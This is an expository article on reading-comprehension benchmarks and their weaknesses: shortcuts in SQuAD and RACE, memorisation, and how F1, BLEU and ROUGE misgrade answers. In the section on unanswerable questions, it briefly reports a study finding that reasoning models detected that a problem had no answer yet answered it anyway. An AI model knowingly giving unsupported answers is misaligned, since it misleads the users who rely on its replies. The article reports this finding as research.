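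The best system scored 66.3% F1 on SQuAD 2.0, closer to the 48.9% achieved by always abstaining than to the human score of 89.5%. The same design scored 85.8% when trained and tested on SQuAD 1.1.

The plausible wrong answers seem to have made the test harder. The same design scored 67.6% on the development set with handwritten unanswerable questions, but 83.0% when the researchers made them automatically by pairing a question with another paragraph from the same article. About half of the wrong answers that systems gave to unanswerable questions were exactly the ones the question writers had planted. The same was true of people's wrong answers, so the planted answers could also mislead a hurried reader.

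Systems nevertheless passed the human score in March 2019, less than a year after the paper came out. Either they had learned to check whether the text supports an answer, or they had found new patterns in the questions.

Sen and Saffari negated questions, changing "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and counted abstaining as the right response. BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstained 97.9% of the time. BERT trained on NewsQA abstained only 24.3% of the time and usually gave the original answer. Sen and Saffari found that the first model may have learned to abstain from a pattern in its training data. In SQuAD 2.0, 85% of the training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable. A model could therefore do almost perfectly by treating these words as a signal to abstain, without understanding negation.

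This pattern can't explain much of the overall score. Only about 5% of the unanswerable questions contain either word, and unanswerable questions make up half of the test, so it affects two or three questions in a hundred. Sen and Saffari also found that models abstained correctly more often when an unanswerable question shared few words with the passage. The models were apparently still relying on word overlap, now as a clue to whether an answer existed.

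SQuAD 2.0 was a better test than the original SQuAD because it no longer guaranteed that the passage contained an answer, which had made it so effective to pick the span that best matched the question. But its unanswerable questions were all written in a single exercise, and a system trained on 43,498 of them could learn the writers' habits along with the skill the questions were meant to test.

### Do current language models still fail?

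The systems in these experiments are obsolete. Most were trained on SQuAD's training questions, while a current language model can answer questions about a passage without any such training, so it has had less chance to learn SQuAD's particular patterns. However, it may be able to answer without using the passage, because SQuAD's paragraphs come from popular Wikipedia articles, which are in language models' training data. Kaushik and Lipton's question-only score of 4.0% therefore cannot be assumed to hold for a model that can recall content from Wikipedia.

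#### Altered passages

In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced SQuAD paragraphs with other versions from Wikipedia's editing history, keeping only edits that left the reference answers in place. They tested newer models on two small sets of difficult cases, selected using older systems' errors. They counted a response as correct if it contained a reference answer or, for an unanswerable question, if the model declined to answer. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1, and from 80.1% to 75.1% on 442 questions from SQuAD 2.0.

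These losses, on questions chosen to be hard, are much smaller than those of 2017. The first is 17 questions. Some of the edits may also have made the question invalid. In a related sample of 210 cases where an edit had misled an older system, human checkers judged 14% no longer valid. If the rate was similar here, invalid questions could account for all of GPT-4o's loss. The researchers also warned that the models may have seen the original questions in training, which would inflate the first score in each pair.

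Irrelevant text still distracts language models, at least small ones. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that putting the sentence "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" made a model favor "Berlin" less strongly. They traced part of the effect to particular components of the network. Switching off the connection between about 1% of these components and the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy. The models they analyzed had at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The failure also differs from BiDAF's, because the irrelevant sentence doesn't resemble the question.

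#### Answering from memory

Researchers can separate reading from remembering by changing the facts in the passage. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They then made ten fictitious versions of each text, replacing the real people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones but keeping the structure and the reasoning needed the same.

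All nine models tested, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse on the fictitious versions when a question required reasoning and its answer had changed. Scores also fell on questions whose answer is stated outright in the text, which are the closest to SQuAD's. When those answers had changed, two small Olmo 3 models lost 9.3 and 6.0 points and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0, though the 6.0 is just within the margin of error. When the answers stayed the same, these three models lost at most 2.2 points, which could be chance. So the invented people themselves don't seem to have been the main difficulty.

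When the models got a fictitious question wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer, which suggests they weren't simply ignoring the passage and reciting what they knew. Memory seems to help less directly, perhaps by making the right phrase easier to recognize when it is already familiar. Human readers also use background knowledge to understand a text, and Tighidet and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much human scores would drop with the same change.

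Other studies disagree about how strongly memory competes with the text. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models often relied only on stored knowledge when they had to combine it with a premise that contradicted it. That task requires more than reading, because the model must use some of what it knows and suspend the rest. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found only a mild conflict when models turned tables of false facts into prose. When a language model graded the results, texts based on false facts scored 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than texts based on true facts. The gap was three to four times larger when a second model did the grading.

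#### Unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should sometimes decline to answer, including SQuAD 2.0 (*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, 2026). The paper called abstention an unsolved problem and found that larger models were hardly better at it. Training models to reason at length before answering made them 24% worse on average. Most of the datasets test something other than reading, such as spotting a false premise or an outdated fact, so this average doesn't show how the models did on SQuAD 2.0.

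A model that fails to abstain may still have understood that the question has no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs inside reasoning models that they had detected that a problem was unsolvable, though they answered it anyway. A pupil who suspects that a question has no answer may also write something, because blanks earn no marks. If models behave similarly, SQuAD 2.0 partly measures how readily they leave a question unanswered.

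The newer evidence suggests that the old problems persist in weaker form. Wu et al. and Tighidet et al. tested models less capable than the best of late 2026, so the remaining losses may be even smaller in the strongest models.

### What a shortcut proves

Taking a high score as evidence of comprehension assumes that a system without comprehension would score low. The shortcut undermines that assumption for SQuAD, and to a lesser extent for NewsQA. It doesn't show that a high-scoring system lacks comprehension, because someone who understood the Super Bowl passage perfectly would also answer "John Elway".

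Suppose a shortcut gets 80 of 100 questions right and a good reader gets 95. A system that scores 80 could be using the shortcut on every question, or it could be reading the passages fairly well and making some mistakes. A system that scores 95 must be doing more than using this shortcut, but it might be relying on additional cues instead of understanding the passages. The total score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right in either case. Questions help distinguish them when the shortcut and a careful reading lead to different answers, but SQuAD 1.1 has too few such questions.

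Jia and Liang's distracting sentences made wrong answers look right, so their results support a conclusion about the 16 systems they tested. Those systems still averaged an F1 of 46.6% with a random distracting sentence in the passage, so they relied heavily on resemblance but also used other information in the text. A claim about a newer model requires testing that model on passages it has not memorized, with wrong answers that look right.

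## Is multiple choice a better examination of comprehension?

A multiple-choice question includes plausible wrong answers, which SQuAD's paragraphs often lacked, but it also gives the reader a short list that contains the right answer. Lai and colleagues offered RACE as a better examination than SQuAD or NewsQA, so it is fair to judge it by the standard they set for those two, which was how well people score.

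### From school examinations to a dataset

RACE consists of reading exercises that teachers in China wrote for the English examinations of students aged 12 to 18. Lai and colleagues collected 519,878 questions from three public websites, then removed duplicate articles, questions that did not have exactly four options, and anything that depended on a picture or table. They also removed questions containing the word "underlined" or "paragraph", because the plain text had lost that formatting. One website stored its answers as images, so the team read them with two character-recognition programs and discarded any answer for which the two outputs differed. This left 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages, which averaged 322 words each.

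One sample passage is set in an English village at a time when the receiver of a letter paid the postage. A young woman named Alice hands a letter back to the mailman, saying that she doesn't have enough money. A gentleman pays for her, and she explains that she didn't need the letter because her fiancé had put signs on the envelope to show that he was well and had found work. One question asks why she handed the letter back. The options include "she had no money to pay the postage", which is close to her own words, and "she had already known what was written in the letter", which is the official answer. A system that matched words would probably choose the first.

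The options can use any words, so RACE can include questions about summaries and attitudes, which are hard to answer with spans. Marking is also simpler. Readers don't choose where an answer starts or ends, so there are no disagreements about boundaries. The score is accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly, and can be calculated without F1 or a collection of reference answers. However, a reader who guesses at random can expect to score 25%.

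### What did people score on RACE?

The "ceiling human performance" of 94.5% in the RACE paper is an estimate of the most that a careful reader could score, not a result from people who took the test. Lai and colleagues inspected questions by hand and judged that 94.5% were unambiguous and had a correct answer.

The people who did take the test were the crowdworkers who labeled its questions by type of reasoning. Their overall accuracy of 73.3% combines 85.1% on the middle-school questions with 69.4% on the high-school questions. (The overall score gives the high-school questions about three times as much weight, roughly in line with their share of the dataset.)

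Trischler and colleagues' counts of unanswerable and ambiguous questions in SQuAD and NewsQA make it possible to compare all three datasets in both ways.

| Dataset | What people scored | Questions judged to have one clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 73.3% accuracy | 94.5% |
| SQuAD | 80.3% EM, or 65.0% in the NewsQA team's test | 94.6% |
| NewsQA | 46.5% EM | 93.6% |

RACE's 94.5% is a judgment of how many of its questions are sound, whereas the 80.3% for SQuAD and 46.5% for NewsQA are the scores of people who took the tests. The three datasets have almost the same share of sound questions, and people who took the RACE test scored below the 80.3% that the RACE paper cites as a weakness of SQuAD.

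Even the scores in the middle column are not directly comparable, because guessing raises accuracy and disagreements over span boundaries lower EM. If the RACE workers either knew an answer or guessed blindly among the four options, their score of 73.3% means they knew about 64% of the answers ((73.3 − 25) ÷ 75).

To explain the low human score on RACE, Lai and colleagues suggested that some crowdworkers may have been careless, since the high-school passages were long and difficult. That is plausible, but carelessness could also explain the low human scores on SQuAD, whose workers were in a hurry, and perhaps on NewsQA, whose testers are barely described. The RACE paper instead treated the other datasets' low scores as evidence against their format.

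### A second test of RACE's questions

Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) checked this explanation in *STARC*, which introduced a rival multiple-choice dataset, OneStopQA. They gave crowdworkers 648 questions from each dataset, paid a bonus for every correct answer, and excluded anyone who failed either of two practice questions. They also tested 12 university students in a laboratory on 216 questions from each dataset. Separately, three crowdworkers judged whether each question had exactly one correct answer.

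| | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' accuracy | 74.8% | 80.7% |
| Laboratory readers' accuracy | 84.7% | 95.3% |
| Questions that all three judges rejected | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Estimated ceiling | 88.8% | 97.9% |

The laboratory readers scored about ten points higher on RACE than the crowdworkers, which supports the carelessness explanation, but they were still almost ten points below the 94.5% ceiling. The same students scored 95.3% on OneStopQA, so they could read carefully. Berzak and colleagues concluded that bad questions were the main reason people fell short of full marks on RACE.

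Berzak and colleagues estimate that 18.3% of the questions are bad, more than three times the 5.5% reported in the RACE paper. Their figure counts only questions that the judges rejected unanimously, so it leaves out those on which they disagreed. In the story about Alice, for example, a reader could defend both answers because the passage never says that she was lying about the money. However, the estimate could also be too high, because three hurried workers might all reject a sound question after missing a fine distinction between options. Berzak and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their own questions were better, and their shorter passages may have made the test easier.

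The estimated ceiling allows for lucky guesses on bad questions. A sound question counts as 1, and a rejected one counts as 1 divided by the average number of options the judges thought correct. For example, if they thought two were correct, a reader guessing between them would pick the official answer half the time.

Human accuracy of 95.3% on OneStopQA is close to the 95.1% F1 that Miller and colleagues' practiced readers reached on SQuAD. Careful people can therefore score about 95% in either format, although the two measures differ. The low human scores on SQuAD and RACE seem to come more from how each test was run and the quality of its questions than from the choice between spans and options.

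### Answering without the passage

A high score on a reading test is weak evidence of comprehension if people can get many of the answers without reading. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave undergraduates reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, without the passages. The students still scored well above chance, and those with higher verbal SAT scores did better. The researchers concluded that the reading task substantially measured things unrelated to reading comprehension.

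Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin disputed this in 1994, and the original team defended its conclusion in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*. But there was little doubt about the basic finding. *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (Powers and Wilson, 1993), a report from the testing organization ETS, accepted that people could answer some reading questions without the passage, even on carefully constructed tests.

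For RACE, Berzak and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with parts of each question missing.

| RoBERTa's accuracy | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| No passage | 47.1% | 37.2% |
| No question | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| Options only | 40.0% | 34.7% |

Without the passage, RoBERTa answered 47.1% of RACE's questions correctly, 22 points above chance. Crowdworkers who had to guess without the passage scored 39.3% on RACE and 31.9% on OneStopQA. On SQuAD, by contrast, QANet's F1 was 4.0% when Kaushik and Lipton removed the passage.

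The people and the model seem to have used different cues. Their correct guesses overlapped on 18% of RACE's questions, about what we would expect if their successes were unrelated (0.471 × 0.393 = 18.5%). Background knowledge would help with some questions, such as another one on the passage about Alice, which asks who thought of using stamps. A reader who has heard of Sir Rowland Hill could answer it without reading the story.

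*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes two ways of guessing an answer from the options alone. In its example, the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can. *BenchMarker* treats the second route as less worrying, since the model has in effect worked out the question and answered it. That is reasonable for a test of general knowledge, but on a reading test both routes let the model answer without reading the passage.

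### How OneStopQA builds its options

Berzak and colleagues wrote 486 questions on 30 *Guardian* articles, each available at three levels of difficulty. Every question has four kinds of answer option. In one example, they ask for the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs, based on a paragraph about Bolivia's exemption from a drugs treaty.

| Option | How it relates to the paragraph | Example |
|---|---|---|
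| A | Correct, usually in different words | Regulating international policy on drugs |
| B | A plausible misunderstanding of the text that contains the answer | Discussing whether indigenous people in Bolivia should be allowed to chew coca leaves |
| C | Refers to another part of the paragraph | Discussing the legal status of Bolivia's constitution |
| D | Plausible, but without support in the paragraph | Negotiating extradition agreements for drug traffickers |

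The team kept the four kinds of option similar in length and tried to prevent the correct one from standing out by its wording. It then tested the questions on 96 people per article, who guessed an answer, read the paragraph and answered again. The team reviewed a question if more than 60% guessed correctly before reading or fewer than 50% answered correctly afterward.

Unlike an F1 score, this design distinguishes between kinds of mistakes. Crowdworkers chose B 10.3% of the time, C 6.8% and D 2.2%, so most of their mistakes came from misunderstanding the relevant text rather than ignoring it.

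Answering OneStopQA's questions also depends on seeing the right part of the paragraph. RoBERTa scored 87.3% when it saw only the text needed for the answer, and 41.1% when it saw only the rest of the paragraph. But OneStopQA was a weaker test than RACE when the researchers hid the question. RoBERTa could often look for the option that the paragraph supported, because the correct option always follows from the text and options B and D usually don't. Well-designed options reduce guessing, but they don't remove every shortcut.

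### How do current models do on RACE?

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent models on 380 RACE questions. The models scored between 86.6% and 96.3% with the passage and between 47.1% and 67.4% without it. For 64.4% of RACE's questions, at least two of three screening models could give the right answer without the passage. RACE has been public since 2017, so some of those answers may come from memory.

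The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored well above the 88.8% ceiling that Berzak and colleagues estimated. Perhaps the judges rejected questions that did have a best answer, or the model had learned which answers examiners tend to want. The two studies also used different samples of questions.

To make guessing harder, Eltahir and colleagues took four questions about the same passage and pooled their 16 options into one list. The model had to match each question with an answer, using each option at most once. This should not lower the score of a model that recognizes the right answer, provided no other option in the list also fits. But a model that had been eliminating three weak options now has many more to eliminate, including the correct answers to the other questions.

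Every model's score fell, from 96.3% to 92.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 89.5% to 63.7% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The long list does not seem to be the main reason. On QuALITY, a test with longer passages, the researchers replaced the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions, and every model did at least as well as in ordinary multiple choice. The weaker models therefore seem to get much of their RACE score by ruling out the few wrong answers they are shown.

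Another remedy is to remove questions that a model can guess, but the results may not last. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 could answer 51.5% of a set of legal questions from the options alone, although the questions had passed a screen against guessing. The same model did no better than chance on questions from Swiss law examinations, where the options were labels such as "i and iii" that referred to statements in the question and meant nothing by themselves. Span extraction similarly requires the reader to point to part of the text, which may be why guessing without the passage worked so badly on SQuAD.

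### What changes when the options disappear?

In their paper on SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues objected that answer options are often unavailable in practice, which makes multiple-choice datasets less suitable for training systems that answer users' questions. This objection is mainly about usefulness, since multiple-choice school examinations can measure comprehension even though students aren't given answer options in later life. It would also apply to multiple choice as a measure of comprehension if systems can recognize answers that they could not have produced.

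There is some evidence that they can, though most of it comes from tasks other than reading a short text. The smaller Olmo 3 model did slightly better on the multiple-choice version of SQuAD than when it wrote its own answers, but part of the difference may come from the scoring.

*LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of audio comprehension, found a larger effect when five models answered the same questions in both formats. About 39% of the free-form answers were partly correct, and the rest divided as follows:

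| | Free-form answer passed | Free-form answer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Right option chosen | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong option chosen | 6% | 15% |

Excluding partly correct answers, models that chose the right option failed to give a good answer in their own words nearly half the time. The options occasionally led models away from a correct answer. On one summarization question, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four then chose a wrong option that was more dramatic than the right one.

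*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 150 questions about one day's news to six chatbots. The chatbots scored 86.9% when given five options and about 70% to 71% when given none. Guessing explains only part of the gap, because a chatbot that knew 71% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score about 77%. The options must also have helped in other ways, such as by letting the chatbots eliminate unlikely answers.

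Deleting the options does not always give a fair comparison, because some questions need them. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) converted two tests of expert knowledge to free-form answers, but had to drop more than half of the questions, which were too vague without the options or had several right answers. RACE's question about the best title for a passage has the same problem, since a reader could suggest many good titles. With options, such questions can be marked automatically. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), a test built on inconsistencies that peer reviewers reported, kept multiple choice because several language models used as graders gave different scores to the same free-form answers.

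### Does the format change which systems come out ahead?

Researchers often use benchmarks to find out which of two systems is better, and a test could rank them correctly even if its scores were misleading.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, compared the rankings produced by 32 benchmarks. They took 20 system designs from 2016 to 2020, trained and tested each one separately on every benchmark, and recorded its EM. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

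tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The tau between SQuAD and NewsQA was 0.87. Twenty designs make 190 pairs, so if there were no ties, about 178 pairs were ranked in the same order on both benchmarks. NewsQA's longer articles, independently written questions and lower human scores made little difference to which designs did best.

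This agreement is reassuring for people who developed systems on SQuAD, but it doesn't prove that either benchmark measures comprehension. Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark whose passages were each 150 random words, with questions made by scrambling the words around the answer. Nobody could comprehend these passages, yet the benchmark ranked older systems, which had not been pretrained on large amounts of text, much as SQuAD did. It did not do so for newer, pretrained systems. A second artificial benchmark, made from strings of facts such as "Mae Jemison profession astronaut", agreed well with SQuAD across both groups.

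The study can't show whether multiple choice measures comprehension better than span extraction, because every benchmark in it used spans. Some were originally multiple choice, but the researchers removed the options.

More recent studies suggest that the format matters most when models have similar scores. On RACE, ordinary multiple choice and Eltahir and colleagues' pooled version gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.87 (a different statistic from Kendall's tau). But Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.3 points higher than gpt-oss-120b in ordinary multiple choice and 11.8 points lower when the options were pooled. In *OmniVCBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, multiple-choice and free-form scores had a correlation of 0.94 across eleven models. Among the four proprietary models it was 0.21, though four is too few for a reliable estimate.

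Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank when they had to write their own answers. Some proprietary chat models moved up, while several openly released ones fell. Both rankings used the same questions, so the changes came from the format and the grading rather than from the researchers' removal of some questions.

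## How do F1, BLEU and ROUGE grade an answer, and where do they fail?

When a question isn't multiple choice, the grading program has to determine whether two wordings give the same answer. Most reading benchmarks have used overlap metrics for this, such as F1, BLEU and ROUGE, which score an answer by the words or word sequences it shares with a reference answer. These metrics don't use the passage or the question, so they need very little compute, but this also causes many of their mistakes.

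### Which benchmarks use which metric?

SQuAD and NewsQA use exact match and F1, even now that language models write their answers instead of selecting spans. For example, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a comparison of many such models, graded each NewsQA answer by its highest F1 against any of the reference answers. Trischler and colleagues also calculated BLEU and another score, CIDEr, but only for the questions in their human test.

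BLEU and ROUGE are more usual for free-form answers. Two well-known datasets that use them are MS MARCO and NarrativeQA.

*MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) uses questions that people typed into Bing. For each question, editors saw about ten passages from web pages and wrote an answer based on them. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) uses 1,567 books and film scripts. Crowdworkers read a plot summary and wrote questions and answers in their own words, on a page that blocked copying. Another worker then answered each question, so most questions have two reference answers. The answers average 4.7 words, and about 44% of them appear word for word in the summary.

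Lai and colleagues mistakenly listed MS MARCO with SQuAD and NewsQA among the datasets with span answers. Bajaj and colleagues' own comparison of datasets describes the answers in SQuAD and NewsQA as spans and those in MS MARCO as "human generated".

MS MARCO's editors were free to copy from the passages, and Kočiský and colleagues observed that many of the answers are short copied spans. FastQA, which can only select spans, did well on the dataset in early 2017. Weissenborn and colleagues reported that it scored about 34 on BLEU and 32 to 34 on ROUGE on the test set, compared with 37.3 and 40.7 for the best system then listed. A later version of MS MARCO added 182,669 rewritten answers. A second editor rewrote an answer if it overlapped heavily with a passage, had poor grammar or made no sense without the question.

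The RACE paper probably named BLEU and ROUGE as metrics for span answers because it counted MS MARCO, which has free-form answers, as a span benchmark. The paper's objection that span benchmarks cannot use plain accuracy applies at least as strongly to free-form benchmarks.

### How BLEU works

BLEU comes from machine translation, where it measures how closely a program's translation resembles those of professional translators. It counts n-grams, which are unbroken sequences of n words. "In March 1996" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram. The calculation has three steps:

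1. For each length i from 1 to n, find the precision Pᵢ, the share of the answer's i-grams that also appear in a reference answer. A repeated i-gram counts only as often as it appears in a reference.
2. Take the geometric mean of these precisions.
3. Multiply by a brevity penalty, BP, if the answer is shorter than the reference.

As a formula:

- BLEU-n = BP × (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/n)
- BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c is less than r, and 1 otherwise

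Here c is the number of words in the answer and r is the number in the reference. BLEU-1 uses single words, and BLEU-4 uses sequences of up to four words.

BLEU penalizes short translations because it doesn't measure recall. Without the penalty, a translation consisting of one word from the reference could get full marks. Translations longer than the reference already lose precision, so only short ones need a further penalty (Papineni, 2002).

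BLEU works badly for short answers. One MS MARCO query was "tablespoon in cup", and the original answer was "16". The rewritten version is "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup." If the rewritten version is the reference, a system that answers "16" is right and has perfect precision. But its answer has one word and the reference has six (not counting "a"), so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 6) and BLEU-1 is 0.007. The same answer gets an F1 of 0.29.

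BLEU-4 has a worse problem with answers of fewer than four words. They contain no 4-grams, so P₄ is 0 divided by 0. If the program treats that as 0, the geometric mean is also 0, even for an answer identical to the reference. A four-word answer has only one 4-gram, so a single different word reduces the score to 0. Some programs add a small correction to avoid this, but then the score of a short answer depends largely on the correction.

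BLEU's creators avoided most of this trouble by adding up the matches over a whole test before dividing, so a short sentence contributed nothing to P₄. On a reading test, however, this pooling gives long answers more weight than short ones, although each question should presumably count the same. *S-Net* (2017), which describes a system for MS MARCO, points out that the official scoring tool pools BLEU in this way but averages ROUGE-L question by question, and concentrates on ROUGE-L for that reason.

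CIDEr also compares n-grams but gives more weight to rare ones, as the isf program did with rare words when searching for a sentence. When the answer is a date, CIDEr should give "1996" more weight than "in".

The NewsQA team's results varied greatly with the choice of metric. The team's model, BARB, answered the same questions as the human testers, so its scores can be expressed as a share of the human scores.

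| Metric | BARB's score as a share of the human score, SQuAD | The same, NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 85% | 72% |
| CIDEr | 71% | 68% |
| BLEU | 59% | 14% |

BARB was some way behind people on NewsQA by F1 and CIDEr, and much further behind by BLEU. Trischler and colleagues did not explain the difference. BARB's answers may have been too short overall. If they had half as many words in total as the reference answers, BLEU's brevity penalty alone would have cut the score by 63%.

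### How ROUGE-L works

Chin-Yew Lin's 2004 paper presented ROUGE as a package of metrics for grading summaries. Reading benchmarks mostly use one of them, ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest common subsequence (LCS). This is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though other words may come in between. The formulas below follow Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task*:

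- P = length of the LCS ÷ words in the answer
- R = length of the LCS ÷ words in the reference answer
- ROUGE-L = (1 + γ²) × P × R ÷ (R + γ² × P)

The constant γ sets the balance between precision and recall. When γ is 1, ROUGE-L is the harmonic mean of the two, like F1. Yang and colleagues used 1.2, which favors recall slightly.

ROUGE-L is therefore close to F1 with word order added, which can change the score. Suppose the reference answer is "They are watching the Olympics" and a system writes "The Olympics are watching". After articles are removed, all the system's words appear in the reference, so F1 is 0.86. The longest common subsequence is only "are watching", so ROUGE-L is lower, at 0.57, but that is still high for an answer that makes no sense.

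When there are several reference answers, F1 uses the one that gives the highest score. ROUGE-L, as Yang and colleagues describe it, takes the best precision and the best recall separately, even if they come from different references. Suppose the references are "1996" and "in March 1996". The answer "March 1996" has a recall of 1 against the first and a precision of 1 against the second, so its ROUGE-L is 1 even though it matches neither reference exactly.

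### One question, three answers

Suppose a question asks when two countries signed a treaty, and the only reference answer is "in March 1996". The table shows how each metric grades three answers, with punctuation and articles removed and γ set to 1.

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | Yes | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| in March 1969 | No | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
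| It was signed in March 1996, according to the article | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Both words of the first answer are in the reference, so its precision is 1. It has two of the reference's three words, so its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.80. BLEU-1 does not measure recall, but it multiplies precision by a brevity penalty, e^(1 − 3/2), which gives a score of 0.61.

The second answer shares two words out of three with the reference, so its precision and recall are both 2/3. It is as long as the reference, so BLEU applies no brevity penalty. The third answer contains the whole reference, so its recall is 1, but only three of its nine words match, so its precision and BLEU-1 score are both 1/3.

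F1 and ROUGE-L rank the wrong answer above one of the correct ones, and BLEU-1 ranks it above both. Any pass mark low enough to accept the full sentence would also accept the wrong year. BLEU-4 can't distinguish the three answers because it gives them all 0. Setting γ to 1.2 changes the ROUGE-L scores to 0.77, 0.67 and 0.55, in the same order.

Over a whole test, such errors could rank a worse system above a better one. On questions like this one, a system that always got the year wrong in this way would have an F1 of 67%, while a system that was always right but answered in full sentences would have 50%. Adding "March 1996" to the list of reference answers would fix the first answer's score, but the third answer's F1 would still be only 50%.

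### What do overlap metrics miss?

Some of the clearest real examples come from two studies by Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues. *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (2019) tested overlap metrics on three datasets, and *MOCHA* (2020) collected 40,000 human judgments of answers to reading questions. In both, people rated each answer from 1 to 5. The last column of the table shows each example's score under SQuAD's F1.

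| Problem | Reference answer | Answer | Human rating | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | grateful | thankful | 5 | 0 |
| Another description of the same people | drug dealers | two men | 5 | 0 |
| Extra words | soundproofed | They are heavily soundproofed to prevent… (14 words in all) | 5 | 0.14 |
| Negation | be angry | Quinn will not be mad at Skylar | 1 | 0.22 |
| Reversed roles | They are watching the Olympics | The Olympics are watching | 2 | 0.86 |
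| Wrong choice between two labels | tip B | tip A | 1 | 0.67 |

In this small selection, the three answers with the highest human rating have the three lowest F1 scores.

In the passage behind the "two men" example, two men who are drug dealers arrive at an apartment to pick up a package. "Two men" and "drug dealers" are therefore both good answers to the question of who comes. But the two answers score 0 against each other on ROUGE-L, and also on METEOR, which accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. "Men" is not a synonym of "dealers", and a reader needs the story to know that the two phrases refer to the same people. Span answers can have this problem too, as when SQuAD's workers gave both "Edinburgh" and "Scottish Parliament building" as the location of the Scottish Parliament.

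Chen and colleagues reported a score of 0.66 for "tip A", although the two answers share one word out of two, which should give 0.5. The SQuAD program probably converted "A" to lower case and deleted it as an article. That would leave "tip", which has perfect precision, so deleting the letter that makes the answer wrong would raise its score.

These metrics handle negation poorly because one word can reverse the meaning of a long answer. Yang and colleagues gave the example of one sentence saying that wireless router radiation "has an impact on people" and another saying that it "has no impact on people". The two sentences have an F1 of 0.94 against each other. This matters in ordinary use because yes-or-no questions and questions asking for names, numbers or similar items made up 47.5% of a sample of real searches on Baidu, a Chinese search engine.

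When the answer is only a number, these metrics score a wrong number correctly. If the reference is "18", an answer of "19" gets 0. But a wrong number earns partial credit when the words around it match, as when the reference is "in March 1969" and the answer gets only the year wrong. Bajaj and colleagues avoided this in some of their early experiments by using accuracy for questions with numerical answers and ROUGE-L for longer text.

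An overlap metric can also fail when a question has several good answers and the dataset lists only one or two. *Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them* (2022) introduced FairytaleQA, a dataset of questions about children's stories, and scored people's answers against those of experts. On the test set, people scored 0.864 on questions about characters, 0.589 on causes and 0.366 on predictions. Readers can reasonably predict different things, so a low score on predictions need not mean that they misunderstood the story. The prediction score was 0.605 on the validation set, so it may rest on few questions. Also on the validation set, a language model trained on FairytaleQA beat people on questions about feelings, by 0.517 to 0.453, probably because it had learned how the experts phrased such answers, as BARB seems to have learned the habits of SQuAD's crowdworkers.

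### How closely do the scores follow human judgments?

Examples show that a metric can fail, but not how often. Researchers have measured this by asking people to judge many answers and calculating the correlation between their judgments and the metric's scores. A correlation of 1 means the two agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

In their 2019 study, Chen and colleagues rated 1,300 answers themselves. Of these, 500 were free-form answers to NarrativeQA questions, and 500 were spans from ROPES, a dataset about causes and effects. The other 300 were free-form answers to questions from SemEval-2018 Task 11, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday situations, after the researchers had removed the options. For *MOCHA*, they had crowdworkers rate answers from six datasets, two of which have span answers.

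In *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021), Risch, Möller and colleagues studied 942 pairs of SQuAD answers. The two answers in each pair came from different people answering the same question. Two of the researchers labeled every pair as different in meaning, roughly similar or equivalent, and a third settled their disagreements.

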